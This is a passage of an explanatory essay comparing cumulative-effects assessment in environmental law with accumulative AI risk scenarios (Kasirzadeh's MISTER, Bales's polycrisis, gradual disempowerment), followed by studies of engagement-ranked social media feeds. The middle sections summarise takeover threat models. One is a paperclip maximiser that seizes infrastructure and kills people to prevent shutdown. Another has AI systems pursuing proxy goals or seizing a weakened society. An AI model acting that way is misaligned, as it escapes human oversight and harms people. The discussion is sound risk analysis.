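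A cap only slows the growth of the total. Reducing the total requires restoration, which is slow. A draft provincial plan for caribou treated cleared strips on higher ground as restored after 35 years, and estimated that those in wet lowlands would take at least 100 years to recover naturally. In July 2026, Blueberry said that an orchard of native plants would help restore industrial sites (The Canadian Press, *Blueberry First Nations says native plant orchard to help restore B.C. industry sites*, 2026). It is too early to tell whether caribou and moose will recover.

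### Proposed reforms

Noble argues for assessing whole regions before companies propose individual projects. A regional assessment would start with a river or a herd, work out how it responds to everything affecting it, and use the result to decide what further development to allow. No single company can do this because it does not know its competitors' plans and cannot change them, so governments would have to coordinate the work and pay for the monitoring.

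In *Looking Up, Down, and Sideways*, Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker (2017) also propose that assessors assume every effect is cumulative unless someone shows convincingly that it is not. Assessors usually ask whether a project has a significant effect by itself, and consider other stressors only if some effect remains after mitigation. Under the proposal, as soon as a project might affect a fish population, for example, the assessor would examine everything else affecting those fish.

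This would not always count against the new project. Sinclair and colleagues imagine an assessment of tidal turbines in Canada's Bay of Fundy which finds that fishing kills far more fish than the turbines would. In that case, limiting the catch would help the fish much more than blocking the turbines. They also want the law to state who must fill gaps in the information, and to make government agencies responsible for forecasting other developments.

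Both proposals depend on someone having the authority to act on the results. British Columbia had a good regional map by 2018, but officials kept approving projects under the same laws.

### The law in Canada and the United States

Canada's Impact Assessment Act of 2019 requires assessors to consider a project's effects in combination with those of other activities, and allows regional assessments. In 2023 the Supreme Court of Canada found that much of the law exceeded federal powers. Parliament narrowed it in 2024 but kept the requirement on cumulative effects. The law applies mainly to large projects, so it does not cover most individual wells, forest roads and logged areas. In 2025 Parliament passed the Building Canada Act, which lets the federal cabinet commit to a project before the usual reviews are complete if it considers the project to be in the national interest.

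The United States has moved further away from cumulative assessment. From 1978, federal regulations told agencies to consider the combined impact of past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, including "individually minor but collectively significant actions". The first Trump administration removed this requirement in 2020, and the Biden administration restored it in 2022. In February 2025, the White House office responsible for the regulations announced it was rescinding all of them, and several agencies rewrote their own procedures later that year. The underlying statute still requires agencies to consider the reasonably foreseeable effects of a proposed action, but does not use the term "cumulative effects".

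In May 2025, the US Supreme Court also limited what an environmental review must cover. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency that approved the railway for not examining the effects of the additional drilling and refining it might encourage. The Supreme Court held that agencies need not assess the effects of separate projects, and that judges should defer to agencies about how far a review should extend. The majority was concerned that long reviews and lawsuits had delayed useful construction. Those delays are a real harm, but narrower reviews of each project make it more important that someone else examines the combined effects of all the projects.

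Blueberry won because it had a constitutionally protected right to something that depended on the total amount of development. People who live near many small projects but have no such right may find it much harder to bring a similar case.

### What each step would require for an AI harm

No government has carried out a full assessment of this kind for AI. For any given harm, it would require the following:

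1. *A valued component:* something specific enough to measure, such as doctors' ability to read scans without software. "Trust" or "society" would be too vague.
2. *Boundaries:* a decision about which people, countries and years to include. One company's users would be a poor choice if most of them also use other companies' products.
3. *A baseline:* measurements from before the product came into wide use, including any trend already under way. Researchers cannot go back and collect these later.
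4. *A list of stressors:* the other AI products and non-AI causes that affect the same component, and those likely to arrive soon. Competing companies would have to share data on usage.
5. *Pathways:* evidence for each link between using the product and the harm, preferably from experiments.
6. *A threshold:* a level at which someone must act, chosen before the results are known. If nobody knows where a system would fail, this has to be a judgement about acceptable risk, as it was for caribou.
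7. *Responsibility:* a body with authority over all the companies involved, and a rule for dividing the work of reducing the total among them.
8. *Monitoring:* repeated measurements of the same thing as companies replace their models, so that a new model does not bring a new baseline with it.

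## Two scenarios in which AI harms combine into collapse

Without such an assessment, the case that AI harms could add up to a catastrophe still rests on scenarios. The philosophers Kasirzadeh, who proposed the accumulative hypothesis, and Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, have each worked out in some detail how it might happen. Neither estimates how likely it is.

### How a small failure could spread

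Researchers on existential risk and researchers on the social harms of AI, such as discrimination and disinformation, have mostly worked separately. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google to speak about the dangers, told CNN that his concerns differed from those of AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". Kasirzadeh argues that social harms can grow into existential ones, which would give the two groups a common problem.

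Her argument uses systems analysis, which describes something as a set of parts, the effects those parts have on each other, and a boundary around them. Researchers have used it to study how shocks spread between banks and how the climate might reach tipping points. Kasirzadeh treats the whole world as one system, concentrates on its economic, political and military parts, and divides the path to catastrophe into four stages:

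1. *Perturbation:* something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. *Propagation:* the failure travels along existing connections. One trading error can set off automated responses from other trading programs, and the loss of one power station can overload the next.
3. *Compounding:* the effects grow as they spread. One system's error becomes another system's input, or the disturbance comes back to where it started and makes the original problem worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance.
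4. *Transition:* the pressure passes a threshold and the whole system changes abruptly, as a glass shatters.

Power grids and financial markets sometimes go through the first three stages, but they usually recover. When local faults blacked out large areas of North America and Europe in 2003, most people had electricity again within days. The repair crews could count on fuel deliveries, telephones and banks. The accumulative hypothesis describes a world where these services are failing too.

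### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER", set in 2040. AI assistants help to run homes and cities, and even mirrors and refrigerators are online. The letters of MISTER stand for the things that have been getting worse:

- *Manipulation:* propagandists use AI to tailor false stories to each person's beliefs, and there are so many convincing fakes that rational public debate is almost impossible.
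- *Insecurity:* criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer be sure that a message from a friend is genuine.
- *Surveillance and erosion of trust:* democracies monitor their citizens much as dictatorships do, and people behave differently because they assume someone is watching.
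- *Economic destabilisation:* automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Companies have resisted the taxes that would pay for a basic income, and the richest 0.1 per cent control over 70 per cent of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems.
- *Rights infringement:* AI systems single people out for unfair scrutiny, and many people keep dissenting opinions to themselves.

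Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once, and billions of people lose electricity. Markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate on restoring order. AI errors that used to be minor now disrupt hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Kasirzadeh concludes that irreversible collapse is a real possibility at this point in the scenario, but does not describe the collapse itself.

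Some of these harms are large. A country that has lost 40 per cent of its jobs is already in crisis before anyone attacks the grid. Kasirzadeh limits the hypothesis to "critically significant" social risks, so she does not claim that every minor harm brings collapse closer. But this limit makes MISTER a scenario in which large harms compound, and it offers little evidence about whether harms as slight as a few lost IQ points could have the same result.

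### How this differs from a takeover

Kasirzadeh's example of the decisive pathway is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It takes control of computers, factories and power stations to make more paperclips, and it may kill people to stop them from switching it off.

She contrasts the paperclip disaster with the accumulative pathway in three ways. The disaster has one source, while the harms in MISTER come from many AI systems that different people built for different purposes. The superintelligence can reach every part of society, while ordinary AI systems each affect a few areas, and the damage spreads to others through particular connections. The superintelligence also becomes harder to stop with every resource it gains, so events move quickly in one direction. MISTER may include partial recoveries, but each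 round of damage leaves society less able to correct the next.

The two pathways also call for different precautions, and Kasirzadeh recommends taking both kinds. She recommends central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the international controls on nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To prevent an accumulative one, she wants many bodies to monitor their own sectors and share what they find, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system.

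### Bales's polycrisis

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make each other worse. Bales begins with three assumptions about the coming decades:

1. No single actor dominates the world. Power remains divided among many governments, companies and other human institutions.
2. AI speeds up social change, but people can still keep up with it, at least with the help of AI tools.
3. AI agents become common, but none has the limitless ambition of the paperclip maximiser.

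These assumptions exclude the usual takeover story, but only at the start. Bales drops them when considering how the polycrisis might end. If one of them is already wrong, for example because a single company has gained an overwhelming lead, the argument does not apply as it stands.

The model consists of three claims. The first, HARMS, is that AI will cause several distinct kinds of harm. The second, INTERACTION, is that these harms will be synergistic, meaning they will do much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. The third, CATASTROPHE, is that the combined harm will be enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe.

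In support of HARMS, Bales lists seven possibilities: cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new or more widely available weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and concentration of wealth and power. Not all of them have to happen. Accidents could become worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, because one fault in a widely used system can affect everyone who depends on it. Bales admits that the list is partly a matter of convenience, since dividing the harms more finely would make it longer.

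Interactions between harms contribute more to collapse. Two harms may reinforce each other directly, as when hackers steal the designs of a weapon that AI helped to develop. Harms can also form a loop. For example, disinformation might disrupt the economy and put people out of work, and those people might then feel alienated and become more receptive to disinformation.

The total harm from a loop of this kind can level off. If each round adds half as much harm as the one before, an initial harm of 1 grows toward a total of 2 (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). If each round adds nine-tenths as much, the total approaches 10. In general, the limit is 1 ÷ (1 − *g*), where *g* is the size of each round relative to the last. If *g* reaches 1, there is no limit. Bales notes that loops are most worrying when they weaken slowly or not at all, but nobody has measured *g* for the loop between disinformation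 and unemployment.

### Four ways to weaken a society's response

Bales's main argument for INTERACTION is more general. Some AI harms could reduce society's capacity to deal with any problem, which would make all the other harms worse. This could happen in four ways:

- *The social contract breaks down.* If AI increases inequality and unemployment, more people will compete for a limited number of elite positions. Some of those who fail may try to overthrow the elite, with support from people who feel left behind. Bales takes this pattern from historical work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson.
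- *Institutions run out of capacity.* Dealing with one emergency uses up staff and money that others need. During the worst periods of Covid, the UK's health services had little capacity to spare. Repeated disasters can also exhaust people until they stop trying.
- *Elites do not act.* A hospital shutdown matters less to someone who can pay for a private hospital. If the people with the most power are protected from the harm, they have less reason to stop it and may not even notice it.
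- *People cannot agree on the facts.* Disinformation and very rapid change could leave people unable to agree on what is going wrong, let alone what to do about it.

This part of the model is the most useful for judging particular harms because it explains how a harm could matter far beyond the damage it does directly. An hour without electricity does about the same damage whoever is in government, but losing the ability to organise repairs makes every later power cut longer.

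*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*, a post on the forum LessWrong, develops a similar idea, that a threat can weaken the ability to respond to threats. HIV damages the immune system, so that otherwise minor infections can kill. Likewise, organised criminals who intimidate witnesses and bribe the police make it harder for a city to fight organised crime. The post says a threat might damage the ability to understand a problem, to coordinate or to act. It also points out that recovery usually becomes impossible well before the final collapse, and that this moment may pass unnoticed. One reader added that an organisation may not learn it has lost an ability until it tries to use it. Bales commented on a draft of the post, so the post is not independent support for his model.

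### Three routes to an existential catastrophe

CATASTROPHE is the most speculative claim, as Bales acknowledges. The first route is extreme concentration of power, in which a few people, companies or countries get most of the benefits of AI and use surveillance and autonomous weapons to keep their position. Institutions that might have stopped them are too weak. Bales suggests that the weakening of governments by AI, described earlier, could lead to this outcome. A weak state is vulnerable to a coup, and the new rulers could then use AI to build a much stronger one.

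The second route is systemic loss of control. Organisations that delegate decisions to AI outcompete those that do not, until AI systems make most of the important decisions. These systems may pursue measurable substitutes for what people want, such as economic output instead of wellbeing. Bales compares this to an academic who gets more citations by publishing papers with errors, because other academics write replies correcting the errors. People may find it hard to change course, because the winners have no reason to and anyone who stops using AI while others continue falls behind.

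In the third route, an AI system takes over after all. A takeover would require less skill and ambition if companies and governments had already given AI systems a lot of power and people were too divided to respond. Concentrated power may also be easier to seize. Bales cites the explanation that the Spanish conquered large parts of South America more easily than North America because no single ruler in North America controlled as much.

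None of the three routes involves a society collapsing after an ordinary shock. Bales suggests only in a footnote that a weakened society would be more vulnerable to a pandemic or nuclear war. His main scenarios end in a bad social order that lasts, while Kasirzadeh's ends in disorder.

### Gradual disempowerment

Bales's second route closely resembles *gradual disempowerment*, an idea from Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. People influence governments and companies by voting and choosing what to buy, and also because these institutions need them as workers, officials and taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could weaken both kinds of influence by replacing human work and thought, even if its abilities improve only in small steps.

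A government that gets most of its revenue by taxing wages has a strong reason to keep workers healthy, educated and reasonably content. If the money came from a few automated companies instead, that reason would be much weaker, even if elections continued. The companies could also use their wealth to influence culture and politics, making it harder for voters to reverse the change.

Gradual disempowerment needs no triggering event. Basic services could keep running and the economy could grow throughout. An accumulative catastrophe involves a society that has become too fragile to survive a shock, but a society under gradual disempowerment might be very stable. That stability would be part of the problem, because people could no longer change their society.

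Some writers treat collapse and disempowerment as one risk. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) defines gradual loss of control as weakening resilience followed by a critical event, but its example is AI displacing workers until they can't afford basic necessities. The difference affects how the danger is measured, because a researcher worried about collapse would examine how well hospitals and governments handle emergencies, while one worried about disempowerment would examine how many important decisions still depend on people.

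Delegating to AI could contribute to both scenarios. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes loss of control as the build-up of many local, often rational delegations to AI, much like the separate choices of the Ithaca train passengers. It also attributes humanity's resilience to having many parts that failed independently. If thousands of institutions delegated to the same few AI models, people would lose influence, and the institutions might also fail at the same time.

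### How much accumulation adds to the risk

If a collapse requires a triggering event, and there is at most one such event a year, then for any year:

risk of collapse = chance of a trigger × chance of collapse if the trigger happens

The second factor measures how vulnerable the society is. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a major shock, and a healthy society would collapse in 1 per cent of such shocks. The risk of collapse is then 0.02 per cent a year, or about 0.4 per cent over 20 years. Suppose instead that AI gradually weakens the society, so that the chance of a shock causing collapse rises evenly from 1 to 10 per cent over those 20 years, while shocks stay as common as before. The 20-year risk is then about 2.2 per cent, more than five times as high. The numbers are invented, but the table shows how the risk depends on how vulnerability changes over time.

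| Chance of collapse if a trigger happens | Total risk over 20 years | Yearly risk at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 0.4% | 0.02% |
| Rises evenly from 1% to 10% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Stays at 1% for 15 years, then jumps to 10% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Rises to 5.5% over ten years, then falls back to 1% | 1.3% | 0.02% |

Harms that never cause a shock can therefore account for most of the risk, and they can be very hard to notice. If the chance of a major shock is 2 per cent each year, there is about a two-thirds chance that none happens in 20 years. A society could become ten times as vulnerable in that time without seeing anything unusual. If a shock then had a 10 per cent chance of causing collapse, the risk of collapse over the next 20 years would be about 3.9 per cent.

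A weakened society can collapse in a smaller disaster than a healthy one would. If a healthy society would collapse only in a once-in-a-millennium disaster, and a weakened one would collapse in a once-in-a-century disaster, the weakening has multiplied the yearly risk of collapse by ten. The accumulative hypothesis is most plausible in this form, because smaller disasters are usually much more common than large ones.

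### Whether MISTER depends on accumulation

One way to judge how much the earlier harms contribute to a scenario is to ask whether a healthy society would recover from the same trigger. In MISTER, the trigger is a simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents, and the answer depends heavily on how long the blackouts last, which Kasirzadeh does not specify. If the electricity came back after three days, a healthy society would almost certainly recover, so distrust and inequality might well explain why this one did not. But almost any society might collapse after a year without power.

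Suppose the year-long blackout would destroy a healthy society 50 per cent of the time and a weakened one 60 per cent of the time. The accumulated harms would then raise the risk by only a fifth, compared with tenfold for ordinary shocks. Most of the danger would come from the attack, and the scenario would be closer to a decisive catastrophe than it first appears.

Accumulation also helps cause the attack, which Kasirzadeh describes as the culmination of escalating cyber threats. AI can raise both factors in the formula. For example, if the yearly chance of a trigger were 4 per cent instead of 2, the total risk with steadily rising vulnerability would be about 4.3 per cent. But if someone can black out three continents, the world is in serious danger whether or not people trust the news, so an ordinary trigger, such as a storm that cuts off electricity for two weeks, would test the hypothesis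 better.

### Why a collapse might not be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without causing human extinction or preventing recovery. She replies that today's world is much more connected than any past civilisation. Covid began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains almost everywhere.

This is a good reason to think that a collapse could be global, with no unaffected neighbours to send help, but not that it would last. Covid reached nearly every country, and most economies were growing again within about a year. For a collapse to be existential, every later attempt to rebuild would also have to fail. Survivors of MISTER would still have books, tools and some people who knew how to use them, though they might struggle to restart industries that depend on parts from around the world.

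The formula for existential risk therefore needs a third factor, the chance that nobody ever recovers. If one global collapse in 20 were permanent, a 2.2 per cent risk of collapse would mean only a 0.11 per cent risk of existential catastrophe, though nobody knows the true proportion. Kasirzadeh also allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis, in which accumulating harms cause a catastrophe that is not existential. The scenario supports that version much better.

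Bales can more easily explain why the outcome would be permanent, because a dictatorship with autonomous weapons would have both a motive to keep people from changing things and the means to do it. After a collapse, there may be nobody trying to prevent recovery.

### Whether the model is too complex to use

A second objection is that so many interacting harms may be impossible to track, which would make the model useless for predicting or preventing anything. Kasirzadeh replies that the model's complexity is an advantage because the world is complex. She considers the paperclip story simple and elegant but thinks it leaves out most of how AI affects society. She proposes monitoring for early warnings and building computer simulations of how the harms interact.

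Kasirzadeh is right that a simple model can be wrong, but a complicated one is useful only if someone can work out what it predicts, and so far nobody can. She acknowledges that hers still lacks a way to tell when disruptions become critical, a systematic method for mapping how they affect each other, and a way to calculate their combined risk. She leaves the thresholds to future work. British Columbia had a detailed map and a monitoring policy, but without thresholds, officials still did not know when to stop issuing permits.

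Kasirzadeh also sees no reason in principle why her hypothesis should be less plausible than the decisive one. She may be right, but that does not show that either is likely. Philosophers also disagree about how much precaution a merely plausible catastrophe justifies.

### Protest, regulation and reversal

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues for including only reinforcing feedback. In both, each harm leads to more harm, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Jedlička argues that people would interpret what was happening to them, organise and fight back.

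People have often resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the early 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly to get rules on the use of AI, and activists have gone on hunger strike against the development of more advanced AI. Skilled professionals who fear for their jobs may be better at organising than the textile workers were.

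Countries also respond differently. Jedlička suggests that the European Union's job protections and social security might help it absorb a wave of unemployment, while the Chinese government can exert tighter control over how companies use AI than the American government does. If countries adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, they are less likely to become fragile at the same time, and some might be able to help others recover.

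Jedlička uses *social singularity* to mean a sudden social change that people bring about because they expect a technological breakthrough. Similarly, a bank can fail because customers believe it will and withdraw their money. A prediction about AI can also turn out false because enough people believe it and stop the technology from developing as predicted.

The criticism of MISTER is fair, but it applies less to Kasirzadeh's theory. Her diagram of the accumulative pathway zigzags to show temporary recoveries, and she discusses how to detect when corrective feedback can no longer contain the damage. The scenario itself, however, includes no effective opposition. People respond to surveillance by censoring themselves, and the protests after the blackouts only add to the chaos. Li and colleagues leave more room for correction. They accept that accumulated harms may contribute to a later catastrophe,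 but note that interventions can weaken a harmful pattern and that the mutual influence between people and the media they choose does not always escalate.

Successful resistance would bring vulnerability back down in the formula, as in the last row of the table, and would reduce *g* in Bales's loops. A law that cut *g* from 0.9 to 0.5 would reduce the total harm by four-fifths without eliminating the original cause.

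Resistance does not always help, though. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička warns that conflict over AI could turn violent, or that a government could crush the resistance and become stronger. He also accepts that events might follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that people might permanently lose control of AI. His paper adds to the possible futures but gives no way to tell which is most likely.

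Bales acknowledges that he deliberately leaves out most of the corrective effects. He concedes that a dramatic accident could lead to careful regulation that also reduces other harms, that AI could make governments more capable, and that a polycrisis might make people warier of a takeover. He sets these aside to study how things could go badly wrong, and compares this to NASA studying how a mission might fail. This is a reasonable way to find dangers, but an estimate of their probability that ignored the corrective effects would be much too high.

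The backups may work less well against slow harm. A commenter on the LessWrong post argued that societies fight back once a threat does serious damage, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the government tightened security so much that it arguably overreacted. But those attacks were sudden and everyone saw them. Leaded petrol, by contrast, was sold in the United States for about fifty years before regulations required busy petrol stations to offer an alternative.

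## Social media feeds ranked for engagement

In both Kasirzadeh's and Bales's scenarios, people become too divided to agree on what is happening or to work together in a crisis. Social media is a good place to look for signs that AI can slowly do this to a society, because companies were using AI to choose what people read long before chatbots became popular. Twitter (now X) introduced its ranked feed in 2016. Researchers have since found that ranking can promote angry and partisan posts, but they have had much more trouble finding lasting effects on readers.

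### How a feed ranks posts

A chronological feed shows the latest posts from the accounts a user follows. A ranked feed usually adds posts from other accounts, and first shows the posts it predicts will get the most *engagement*, meaning actions such as clicking, replying or watching to the end. In April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten types of engagement, including replying, reposting and lingering on a post for at least two minutes (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*).

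In simplified form, the system works as follows:

1. It collects posts that it could show the user.
2. For each post, a model trained on past behaviour predicts how likely this user is to take each action.
3. It multiplies each prediction by a weight, which reflects how much the company values that action, and adds up the results.
4. It shows the posts with the highest scores first, records what the user does, and uses the record to improve its predictions.

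Suppose a user could see either a neighbour's video about mending a bicycle or a clip mocking people who vote as the user does. If asked, the user would choose the bicycle video. The weights and predictions here are invented:

| | Weight | Bicycle video | Mocking clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 1 | 20% | 15% |
| Chance of a reply | 20 | 1% | 5% |
| Expected seconds watched | 0.02 | 15 | 20 |
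| **Score** | | **0.70** | **1.55** |

The mocking clip ranks first, mainly because the user is more likely to reply to it. An angry reply counts as much as a friendly one, so the system can promote clips that anger the user even if nobody at the company wants that. If the user replies, the system may raise its estimate of the chance of a reply to similar clips from 5 to 6 per cent, which increases their score to 1.75.

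The company could also predict whether the user would want to see each post. If the chance is 80 per cent for the bicycle video and 20 per cent for the clip, giving this prediction a weight of 2 puts the bicycle video ahead, by 2.30 to 1.95. But companies have far more data on what people click than on what they say they want. Asking people what they like also has problems, as it does with chatbots trained on users' approval.

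### What Twitter's ranking promoted

To find out how often this happens on a real platform, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts in each person's ranked feed, and the team also collected the ten latest posts from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order.

The ranked posts were more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24 standard deviations (equivalent to 3.6 points on an IQ scale). The largest difference was in anger, as people writing political posts seemed angrier in the ranked feed by 0.75 standard deviations. Reading the ranked posts also made people feel slightly worse about their political opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations.

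Participants rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, so ranking was not generally showing people things they disliked. But they rated the political posts in the ranked feed 0.18 standard deviations lower than those in the chronological feed. The mocking clip is therefore a fair example of the political posts that ranking selected, but not of the ranked feed as a whole.

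Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed made up of the ten posts each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mostly because it left out attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers themselves evidently want some of the hostile posts, so a company that gave people exactly what they asked for would still show them. When the researchers broke ties in favour of posts without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without becoming more one-sided.

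### Experiments that changed people's feeds

The audit measured how people felt just after reading a post, and those feelings may not affect what they think a week later. To test for longer effects, researchers have to change what some people see and compare them with people whose feeds stay the same.

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) found no significant change in their political knowledge, their views on issues or their hostility towards the opposing party (*affective polarisation*). Other experiments in the same collaboration showed users fewer reposts or fewer posts from like-minded sources, and also did not change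 political attitudes (Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*).

The chronological feed changed several things at once, which makes the result harder to interpret. Facebook users saw fewer uncivil posts but more political and untrustworthy ones. If these changes pushed attitudes in opposite directions, their effects could have cancelled out.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), which *Science* published in 2025, describes an experiment that changed only users' exposure to hostile political posts on X. A language model checked political posts for eight features, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and the team counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American users, whose feeds were left unchanged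 for the first three days. In one part, a browser extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, so that users saw 91 per cent fewer of them than a control group did. In the other, it added hostile posts, and users saw 23 per cent more.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts rated it 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of rising hostility between the American parties.

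That comparison shows that the effect is not trivial, but not what happens after the first week. The effect must fade or level off at some point, because if people kept getting 2.5 degrees colder every week, even someone who began at 100 would reach zero within ten months. The follow-up survey took place the day after the experiment, too soon to show how long the change lasted. Hostile posts also made people angrier and sadder while scrolling, but the survey showed no lasting difference in emotions.

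The experiment had no measurable effect on how often people visited X or how long they stayed. If that holds in larger trials, a company could show fewer hostile posts without losing much business. Political posts got more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts got no more than other political posts. This suggests that ranking may promote hostility partly by promoting politics in general.

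### Switching the algorithm on and off

All of these trials either began with people who were used to ranked feeds or did not distinguish them from people who were not. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) could distinguish them because X let users choose their feed. Before the experiment, 76 per cent of the 4,965 participants used the ranked feed and 24 per cent used the chronological one. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it.

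Switching ranking on moved people's views in a conservative direction. Switching it off did not move them back:

| Share of users who | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Were unfavourable to Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
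| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The difference between the two groups looks real, although a significant effect in one group and an insignificant effect in another can differ only by chance. On an index combining all the political questions, switching ranking on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If switching it off simply reversed that effect, people who began on the ranked feed would have moved 0.12 the opposite way. Instead they moved 0.02 in the conservative direction, and the reported figures imply a margin of error of less than 0.05. This group was also about three times as large, so an effect there should have been easier to detect.

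Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed more posts from conservative activists, and some users began following them, so their posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. By the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to ranking contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had not switched. Users keep following the accounts they have added until they make the effort to unfollow them.

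The experiment is good evidence that the lists changed, but weaker evidence that opinions changed permanently, because it did not switch the same people to the ranked feed and then back again. The people who had originally chosen a chronological feed may also have reacted differently because they were unusual in some way, such as wanting more control over what they read. Adjusting for age, education and other measured traits did not remove the difference, but this adjustment can't account for personality.

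The table also gives a reason to doubt that the effect keeps growing. After seven weeks of ranking, the new users were about as unfavourable to Zelensky as people who had used the ranked feed all along. If every year of exposure added more, the long-term users should have been much more unfavourable. This comparison is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly choose who used the ranked feed before the study.

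A shift towards conservative views is not a harm in itself, and another company's system might push people the other way. It is more worrying that a company may be able to change users' opinions about a war without their realising it. The experiment found no effect on affective polarisation.

### What a short trial can miss

These results could mean that ranking does little political harm. Two independent teams, studying different platforms, found that switching to or from a ranked feed had no detectable effect on affective polarisation. The effects that researchers did find were small.

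But these trials could miss a real harm that takes years to build up in each person, or one that affects the whole network, including people who don't use a ranked feed.

The second could happen because the people who write posts also learn from the response. Li and colleagues describe research showing that people who received positive feedback for expressing moral outrage were more likely to express it again. People also adjusted to the norms of the users around them. The research measured what people wrote, so they may not have felt any angrier. But if ranking gives outraged posts a larger audience and more likes, users may learn to write more of them. Their followers would then see those posts in any kind of feed.

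Suppose that years of ranking have raised hostility by 10 points among all users, and that reading a ranked feed adds another point. An experiment that moves a few thousand people to a chronological feed will measure an effect of 1 point instead of the full 11, because everyone else still has a ranked feed and keeps writing the same kind of posts. The control group has the same problem as an environmental assessment that uses already damaged land as its baseline.

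Experiments in which people leave a platform avoid part of this problem, because those people no longer see the posts. In one from 2018, which Gauthier and colleagues cite, leaving Facebook reduced political polarisation. This fits the idea that the harm comes from what everyone posts, but people who leave Facebook also stop seeing political news there, which may explain the result instead.

Different trials could separate the possibilities. The table shows what each would find if only one explanation were true:

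| Who changes feed, and for how long | The harm is small | It builds up over years in each user | It works through the whole network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some users, for weeks | Little difference | Little difference | Little difference |
| Some users, for years | Little difference | A growing difference | Little difference |
| Whole communities, for years | Little difference | A growing difference | A difference between communities |

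All existing experiments comparing ranked and chronological feeds are in the first row, where the three explanations predict the same result. A trial in the second row could randomly keep some users on a different feed for several years, switch others back after a month, six months or two years, and survey everyone again later. This would show how much each period of exposure adds and how quickly people recover.

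To detect an effect on the network, researchers could choose some communities at random and change the feed for 90 per cent of the users in each. If the other 10 per cent also became less hostile than similar people in communities where no feeds had changed, the effect must have reached them through other users. Researchers should also track what people write, since posting would probably change before attitudes did.

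Such trials would be difficult. Users follow people in other towns and countries, so the communities would not be fully separate. Using whole countries would reduce that problem but leave few places to compare, and an election or a war in one of them could hide the effect of the ranking system. A company could instead introduce a new ranking system country by country, in random order, at little extra cost. Outside researchers can't do this without the company's help, and the experiments companies run for their own purposes are often too short. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records testimony from Arvind Narayanan, an expert on recommendation algorithms, that very short experiments were common practice at Meta.

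### Differences between users

Even a long trial could miss a serious harm if it reported only averages. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better mood for some, worse mood for others and little or no change for the rest. These associations do not show that social media caused the changes in mood.

The evidence is mixed on whether the effect differs by political party. In the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, Republicans and independents seemed to account for the change in opinions, while Democrats' views barely moved. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant differences between groups, including political parties. Neither study was large enough to rule out a strong effect on a small minority.

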